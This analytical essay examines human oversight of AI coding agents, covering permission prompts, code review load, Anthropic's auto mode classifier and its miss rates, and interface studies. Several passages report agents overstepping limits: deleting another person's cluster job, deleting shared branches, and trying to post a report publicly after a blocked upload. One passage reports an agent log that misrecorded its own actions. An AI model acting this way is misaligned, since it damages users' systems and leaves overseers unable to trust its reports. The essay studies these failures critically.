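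There are at least three other ways to get the same numbers. The simplest is that a user who has turned off the prompts has lost the place where she used to say no. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and refuses a request in another 10%, so that she steps in during 15% of turns. Later she approves everything automatically and interrupts 9%. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, and she steps in less than before. (The 10% is invented.)

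Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching, a possibility Anthropic mentions in a footnote. The two ends of the curve also represent partly different people. The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The high-session end excludes people who tried the tool and gave up, and heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

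Only some of the reasons people gave for stopping the agent were about errors, according to Claude's classification. In 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the person had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they stop the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

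Anthropic may still be right. If experienced users had simply stopped looking, interruptions should have fallen, but they rose by four turns in a hundred. The Decoder describes this increase by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is also fair. But "active monitoring" could mean anything from reading each change to checking the terminal only when it has been quiet for too long. There is also no detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns contained something worth stopping.

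Two further results cast some doubt on the optimistic reading. Among companies that build on Claude through its API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff were surely gaining experience, yet they intervened less. This doesn't contradict the finding on interruptions per turn, which is a different measure, but it does show how much the conclusion depends on the measure used.

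### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and the difference grows as tasks get harder. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Each question is a checkpoint that the agent sets for itself. This resembles escalation, except that the person receives a question about the work instead of the whole case.

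The agent asks more when the work is harder, which gives some support to Ide and Talamàs's assumption that an AI recognises the problems it can't solve. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the person a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

Other stops have little to do with self-knowledge. In 12% of stops the agent lacked a password or other access, which would halt any program, and in 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode affect how often it asks. An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, and a programmer used to its questions may assume from the silence that the work is correct.

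In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own engineers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. In interviews, they described handing over mainly tasks that were easy to check or had low stakes. Several worried about the problem Bainbridge described, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": supervising the agent takes the coding skills that they might lose by using it. Some occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it.

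### Twice as many changes to review

The programmer's work then goes to a colleague for review, however closely she has watched the AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

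The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 rate of 21.2 a month. AI may not explain all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use, up to 1.46 times the earlier level in the main estimate. The cause of this growth is also partly unclear, because people who produce more also use the tools more.

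The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests at the start and 68% at the end. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. The figures imply roughly the following for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

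| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the number approved without comment almost tripled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all. Late in the period, the company also began to accept some pull requests with AI review and automatic approval. For those changes, the programmer's supervision of the agent may have been the last human check.

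Human review declined because there was too much to review. A comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month suggests that reviewers did not treat AI code as needing less review. After the mandate, pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review, attracted about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

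### What the revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no visible damage from cutting back human review, though there should have been some if review had been catching many errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within two weeks than to open a new feature there.

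They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, but the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%. Because volume also grew, about five times as many pull requests ended without a merge, which means people or bots were still turning work away.

For some pull requests, human review may have been mostly a formality, and the AI reviewers may have caught part of what people used to catch. But the revert rate reflects only errors that somebody noticed and traced to a particular change, so it may miss more errors when fewer people read the code. It also covers only the short term. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

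Reviewing a colleague's changes also teaches a programmer how that part of the system works, which she may need to know when it fails at night. If this learning stopped, the revert rate would not reflect it for a long time, if ever.

The company is a favourable case in other ways too. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was only 12% and statistically uncertain, so firms with a lot of old code can't assume that their output will double.

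### Review in public projects

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, and that share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it.

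The paper's "fleet operators" fit that explanation. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, but that rate was only about 50% at the beginning of 2024, before agents were in use. So their work was already getting less review than other contributors' work, and agents probably amplified that habit.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of them came from people who did not own the code, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work people did without AI. Outsiders may be using AI for small, harmless fixes. If that is not the reason, review is weakest where the author knows least about the code and is least able to catch the agent's mistakes.

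### Written code and released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies how successive generations of AI coding tools affect productivity. The title refers to the difference between a merged pull request and a product. Before users get a new version, someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it.

Suppose that writing code makes up a third of the work behind each of a firm's releases. If AI makes that part three times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by only about 29%. Even if writing code took no time at all, the increase would be only 50%. The firm gains little from still faster coding because the remaining work, including review, limits how often it can release.

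A firm that worries about unread code could require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior one. At the output that He and colleagues measured, this would take a lot of the senior engineers' time, which is the scarcest on the team. In a team of seven junior and three senior engineers, where each person opens 44 pull requests a month and nine in ten are AI-authored, the juniors would produce about 277 such changes a month. Each senior would have to approve between four and five every working day, which would take an hour and a half a day at twenty minutes per change. If the seniors spent only one minute on each, it would take them under five minutes a day, and the record of approvals would look the same.

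## Permission prompts in coding agents

A programmer using a coding agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, usually in the middle of other work, whereas a senior engineer with four or five changes to approve each day could read them properly if her firm gave her the time. The most detailed figures on how people answer these prompts come from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for permission by default before most file edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company then gave most of these decisions to an automated check.

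### What the user sees

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to the surrounding program to read a file, edit one or run a command. The program checks each call against the user's settings. It allows some immediately, such as reading a file in the project, but for most others it pauses the agent and asks the user for approval.

The example permission prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the heading "Bash command", meaning a text command to the computer's operating system. Below it are a short description, "Run the test suite", the command, `npm test`, and a notice that it requires approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked about it again, approve it and switch to auto mode, or reject it. The second and third options also reduce the number of later prompts.

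The agent writes the description of what it is about to do, and a busy user may read nothing else. Even the command may not reveal enough. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A permission prompt would have shown a valid command with a plausible job name. To refuse it, the user would have had to notice that the job might be someone else's.

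### How the prompts disappear

In Anthropic's coding agent, "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends for file edits, but is permanent within the project folder for a shell command. Permission for a shell command covers its wording rather than its effects, so approval of `npm test` still holds after someone changes what the project defines as its tests.

Users can also write their own allow-rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules hardly restrict anything. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python, which can run a program that does almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter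 of users had in effect given up the check on shell commands.

Other users skip nearly all the prompts by using a mode called "bypass permissions". A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first time someone uses it, they see a request to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The request doesn't appear again.

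A narrow rule that allows one harmless test can improve oversight, because a programmer who no longer confirms that test forty times a day has more attention for other requests. A rule that allows all Python commands saves the same clicks, but the programmer also no longer sees the requests worth reading.

These shortcuts also affect the approval rate, because it reflects only the prompts that people still answer. Those prompts come from users who kept them on and cover commands they had not already allowed. Such users may read more closely than the rest.

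### Prompts approved, plans rejected

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. The engineering post in March reported 93%, so if Anthropic counted the same way both times, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% in less than five months. Most requests are probably harmless, and someone who read them carefully would approve those too. Anthropic still takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

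A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. The sales manager can quickly tell whether she wants a chart for each region, but she may not know whether a database command is safe.

The 39% rejection rate may also have little to do with errors. A Claude Code user who doesn't accept a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. A manager might choose this because she wants one chart instead of five, or because the plan doesn't exclude cancelled orders. Both count as rejections, but only the second catches a mistake. People have less reason to express a preference at permission prompts, since few care how the agent runs a test suite. Many people who see a plan also chose planning mode, so they probably expected to comment on it. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many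 faulty plans users accepted.

The two percentages also measure different things, since a task usually has one plan but many prompts. If a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt, she has a 39% chance of refusing at least one of 16. In a task with 16 prompts, she would therefore be as likely to object to at least one command as to the plan. In practice, refusals probably cluster among certain users and tasks, which would make the chance lower for most people. But the gap between 3% and 39% still exaggerates how much more often people object to plans than to commands.

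There is a good case for asking people to make a few large decisions, because someone with five minutes to supervise an agent can either read one plan properly or give each of fifty prompts six seconds. However, some harmful details don't exist yet when the agent writes its plan. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine. Careful plan approval can stop an agent from doing the wrong task, but another safeguard is needed to stop harmful commands within an approved task.

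People may not judge the large decisions independently either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Of those who had already stated the opposite preference, 60% switched. Because both options were reasonable, following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment does not measure how many errors people catch. But it suggests that someone who discusses a plan with an agent may not have formed her own view of it.

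### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic paid for an experiment to measure how many dangerous requests people stop. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

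The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both checks and stopped any command that either one caught would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their help would have been most useful. On these figures, a person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to the automated check.

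Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though part of the decline may be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later group. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands if they had kept refusing at the early rate.

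By the end of a long session, the testers may have barely distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones. They refused 5% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that 3% rate, their refusals were close to random. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people doing different work.

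### Whether the result carries over

The testers would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the whole project, and they had some reason to think that nobody would let a paid tester do real damage. An engineer working on her own company's database has more to lose and knows better what a command would destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would make many people more careful than usual.

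Another experiment suggests that the set-up strongly affects how many overreaching actions people stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks and requests differed, so neither number is a general human detection rate. Even 60% is well below 89%, but those two percentages come from different commands.

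Anthropic commissioned and published the study itself, and it also sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can run for hours without stopping. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, but not to dismiss a difference this large. The experiment makes it likely that auto mode stops clearly dangerous commands more often than an inattentive user does, but it gives much less information about attentive users. Anthropic concedes in the engineering post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully reviews every action.

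The evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

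These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in each mode. For example, if the safety systems flagged 500 of 10,000 manual sessions, about 32 of the 10,000 would contain serious unrequested harm. If they flagged 2,000 of 10,000 auto sessions, 48 would contain it, so such harm would be more common in auto mode despite the lower percentage. These flag rates are invented, and the real ones could just as easily make auto mode look better than the published comparison does.

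Users also chose their mode, and Anthropic's guide suggests manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have been what the user wanted, because someone who did not ask for a deletion can still knowingly approve it when prompted.

The productivity figure has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But people who run many agents gain the most from turning off prompts. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December and used auto mode every day. He would probably open more pull requests than his colleagues even without auto mode. Anthropic reports no comparison of the same people before and after they switched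 to auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the program first applies the user's rules, but suspends those broad enough to allow almost any command. It then lets through reads and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action. The classifier checks for actions that destroy something irreversibly, send data outside or go beyond what the user asked for.

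The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. The BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4 in the chat had no such protection, nor does a programmer who reads "Run the test suite" above a command. The disadvantage is that the classifier sometimes lacks the information to determine whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

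The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
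|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because an agent that is needlessly blocked every dozen actions can't work alone for long. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to put it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. Claude Code normally notifies the user of a block and lists the action so she can still approve it by hand. The permission prompts return only if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. Auto mode then pauses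 until the user approves the action.

This kind of escalation should mean that a larger share of the prompts a person sees concern dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in March, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Roughly one blocked action in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 for a user who reviews every action by hand. But Anthropic's guide says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. A user who has seen several of these false alarms may start approving the prompts by reflex too.

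Like the approval rate, the number of blocks doesn't show how well the check works until someone reviews whether the blocked actions should have been stopped. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which the company took as evidence that the classifier was working. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

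### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode in March 2026 as an option between approving every command and skipping all checks. It became the normal setting within months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research preview on the Team plan, which users have to switch on |
| 14 August 2026 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
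| Last week of October 2026 | Planned start of the rollout as default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans |

According to the newest version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code starts in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. This default is no longer limited to certain plans. An administrator can still turn auto mode off, and users can return to manual approval.

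The October step extends the automated check beyond programming. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* describes how the company merged its office agent with its chat product, so people who came to ask a question can now hand over a task in the same place. But the published test results are all for Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on an email to a client or a change to a shared calendar.

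Auto mode would have saved the sales manager several clicks but left the mistake in the report. Its classifier checks whether an action is dangerous, and a query that counts cancelled orders as sales would pass because it destroys nothing and sends nothing outside the company. She would still have to check whether the figures are right, but without the prompt that showed her the query.

### When the request is ambiguous

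The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but in daily work it is often unclear what the user has allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions.

The researchers attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work they tested, and don't regard the two results as contradictory. The difference is partly due to edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because version control records them and people can review them later, which moves the check from the permission prompt to output review. The test dates from April, before Anthropic revised the classifier, so the current rate may be different.

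Anthropic's engineers had found a related weakness. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

The user can answer such questions better than any classifier because she knows what she meant. Someone who asked an agent to delete old branches can say immediately whether she meant the ones on the server too. Ji and colleagues compared auto mode with the correct answers, not with people, so their test doesn't measure how much better users would do. It still suggests that an agent should ask the user about intent, even if a machine is better at spotting destructive commands. By default, however, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking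 clarifying questions, though the agent still asks when the user's instructions call for it.

### What people should still check by hand

Anthropic recommends that users keep reviewing Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. To do this without going back to approving every action, they can write a rule that always prompts them before a particular one, such as sending new code to the shared repository.

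Saving human attention for the most consequential actions is sensible, but the experiment gives little reason to think that fewer prompts are enough. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. An engineer who gets a single prompt before changing her own company's live database has much more reason to read it than they had, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether she would catch 20% of the dangerous changes or 90%.

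Willison (2026), in a post that shares its title with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have dealt with them.

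Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If the sales manager's agent could read the orders database but not change it, neither she nor a classifier would have to catch a command that deletes orders. Anthropic objects that someone must configure each new capability in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, and that work requiring network access breaks the isolation. The manager's agent would need an exception to email the directors, and she would have to decide whether that exception covered anyone else.

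## Making an agent's work checkable: experiments with plans, logs and diagrams

An automated check can stop a dangerous command, but somebody still has to decide whether the finished work is right. When reviewers miss errors, as most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers did at the permission prompt, they may be careless, or the work may be presented in a way that makes errors hard to spot. Employers can respond to carelessness with training, breaks or different incentives, but fixing bad presentation requires a better interface. Several experiments help distinguish between these causes by changing how people see an agent's work.

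### One run, two displays

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of displaying an agent's finished work. In the "chat" version, participants saw the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output, in a window modelled on Anthropic's Cowork. In the "workflow" version, they could also open a diagram of what the agent had done. Each box was an operation, such as reading a file, and lines showed how data passed from one operation to the next. Clicking a box showed its inputs, settings and outputs. In both versions the agent had already done the work and the person carried out an output review, so the "chat" version is not an example of the chat pattern, despite its name.

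The 20 participants were aged 18 to 32 and used agents at least weekly. Seven had recently built or edited an automated workflow. Each participant reviewed two or three tasks and used both versions, which gave 23 sessions per version.

The errors were real. The researchers wrote several prompts for each task, ran the agent and picked a run that had gone wrong, either because the prompt misstated the task or because the agent did not follow the prompt. They then replayed the same run to everyone who reviewed that task. (Slack, in the table, is a workplace messaging service.)

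| Task | What went wrong | Correct verdicts, chat | Correct verdicts, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs for a job that required living in Europe | The agent took a fictional place for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Send relevant news articles to Slack and the rest to a spreadsheet | The prompt swapped the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List 20 books, with separate sheets for fiction and non-fiction | The prompt left out the non-fiction sheet and the sorting by price | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
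| Add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent added the old ones too | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The same people used both versions, so differences in how careful they were can't easily explain the gap. Participants also understood the work better with the diagram, recalling 94% of the agent's main steps compared with 78% without it.

### The missing third sheet

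In the book task, the agent had to collect details of 20 books from a website, infer their genres, sort them by price and save three lists: all the books, the fiction and the non-fiction. The prompt contained instructions to put all 20 books in Sheet 1 and the fiction in Sheet 2, but did not mention a third sheet. The agent followed those instructions.

A reviewer with the chat version sees a completed checklist and a spreadsheet with two sensible lists. Neither list shows that a third is missing, so she has to go back to the original task and count. A reviewer with the diagram can see that only two branches write to the spreadsheet. One participant reasoned that there "should be a third branch".

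However, the diagram does not contain the missing requirement. Participants had a description of the workplace task, and somebody else had written the faulty prompt. At work, the reviewer has often written the prompt too, and if she forgot the non-fiction list then, she may not notice later that it is missing. The study therefore probably overstates how many prompt errors people catch in daily work, with or without a diagram.

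The customer review task is closest to the sales manager's problem. The agent read the reviews already in the spreadsheet but never used them to filter the new batch, and the final sheet gave little sign of this. Two of six participants noticed that the connection between the two steps was missing from the diagram. A diagram of the sales report would similarly show orders going from the database to the charts without a step that removes cancelled ones, but the manager would still have to think to look for that step.

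The error in the CV task was factual, so a diagram can show that the agent read the candidate's address, but not that the place doesn't exist.

### How far 46 sessions go

In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct verdict were about 14 times higher with the diagram, but the margin of error runs from about 2 times to more than 100. Half of the raw difference comes from the news task. Without that task, participants were right in 6 of 17 chat sessions and 10 of 17 workflow sessions, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

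A larger problem is that every run contained an error. Somebody who called every run a failure would have got a perfect score, so the study measures the detection rate but not false alarms. The result would look the same if the diagram had only made people more suspicious. Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, because in the tasks where the diagram's structure showed the error, 70% of those who found it said the diagram had helped.

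In the recordings, some participants compared sources while reviewing, for instance by checking the prompt against the output. Others looked only at the output, or at the output and the diagram without comparing them.

| | Chat | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Compared sources | 6 of 10 correct | 11 of 13 correct |
| Did not compare | 1 of 13 correct | 4 of 10 correct |

Both care and presentation seem to matter. Participants who compared sources did much better in either version, and those who saw the diagram also did better, whether or not they compared sources. But some participants may have compared sources because they had already noticed something odd, so the comparison may not fully explain their better results.

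One participant who wrongly passed the CV task had counted three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet. The participant compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Most people read bank statements this way, and it works because banks rarely get the total wrong.

### What the step-by-step log hid

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

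In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that could not be undone. The agent logged its actions in text and screenshots. Even so, participants and the agent together made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

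In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found the log long and repetitive, so an estimate that changed the answer was easy to miss among dozens of routine actions.

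The log could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Still, a better log would not have prevented every mistake. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

### A flowchart and a checklist

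For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log stayed available in all three.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average minutes per answer |
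|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 |

The flowchart did worst, which seems to contradict the result for Wu and colleagues' diagram. The kind of error may explain this. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible order of steps easy to see, but it hides an estimated price inside one of them. Wu and colleagues' diagram likewise helped most when the error was in the connections between steps, and least in the CV task. The comparisons also differ, since Wu and colleagues compared their diagram with having no diagram, while the flowchart was compared with two other summaries. Each summary also came with its own questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder.

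The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This table's counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

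| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them. The two additional correct verdicts came from people no longer rejecting correct answers.

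The change in confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary log were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, but that difference disappeared with the new interface. A firm that asks for a second opinion whenever a reviewer feels unsure would lose a useful signal by switching to the new interface.

The green ticks may be responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. An automated version that relied on that account would have the same risk.

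These estimates are very uncertain. The rise in confidence on missed errors could be anything from almost nothing to very large, and the gain in speed could be due to chance. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear among busier people.

### Why users changed their criteria

A list of requirements is useful only if users know what they want, but participants in the first Microsoft study often changed their minds. Some added dishes after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the result. One participant noticed the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

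In the aquarium task, prices varied by day. The three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. They could not have specified this in the original request because they learned about the daily prices only after the work had started, and they would not have faced the choice when approving a plan either.

A reviewer therefore has to decide both what counts as correct and whether the agent achieved it. A better model might make fewer mistakes with the prices, but it could still use a calculation the family doesn't want. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions in the later displays because it showed them choices the agent had made on their behalf. If the agent asked about every such choice as it worked, it would constantly interrupt them.

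### Taking part in the plan and the execution

The user can take part before the result is final, while there is still time to change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including setting an alarm, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent acted in a simulation and ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by current standards.

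One group edited the plan, one supervised its execution, one did both and one did neither. Those who edited the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who supervised the execution could approve each action, give feedback or specify the action themselves.

User involvement helped when the plan or its execution had errors to fix. The agent turned each main step of a plan into a single action, so if a step contained two actions, it could lose one of them. Users could prevent this by splitting the step. During execution, they could correct a wrong action before the agent moved on. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and the user stepped in where necessary during execution.

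But involvement also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks it made the plan worse. Three of the six tasks started with a correct plan, which editing could not improve and might damage. Users deciding whether to edit a plan don't know if it is already correct.

The tasks make it hard to say when involvement is worth the effort. All three tasks that people had rated as high-risk, such as the credit card payment, started with a faulty plan, while all three low-risk tasks started with a correct one. If editing helped more in the high-risk tasks, the reason could be the faulty plans or the greater care people take with money.

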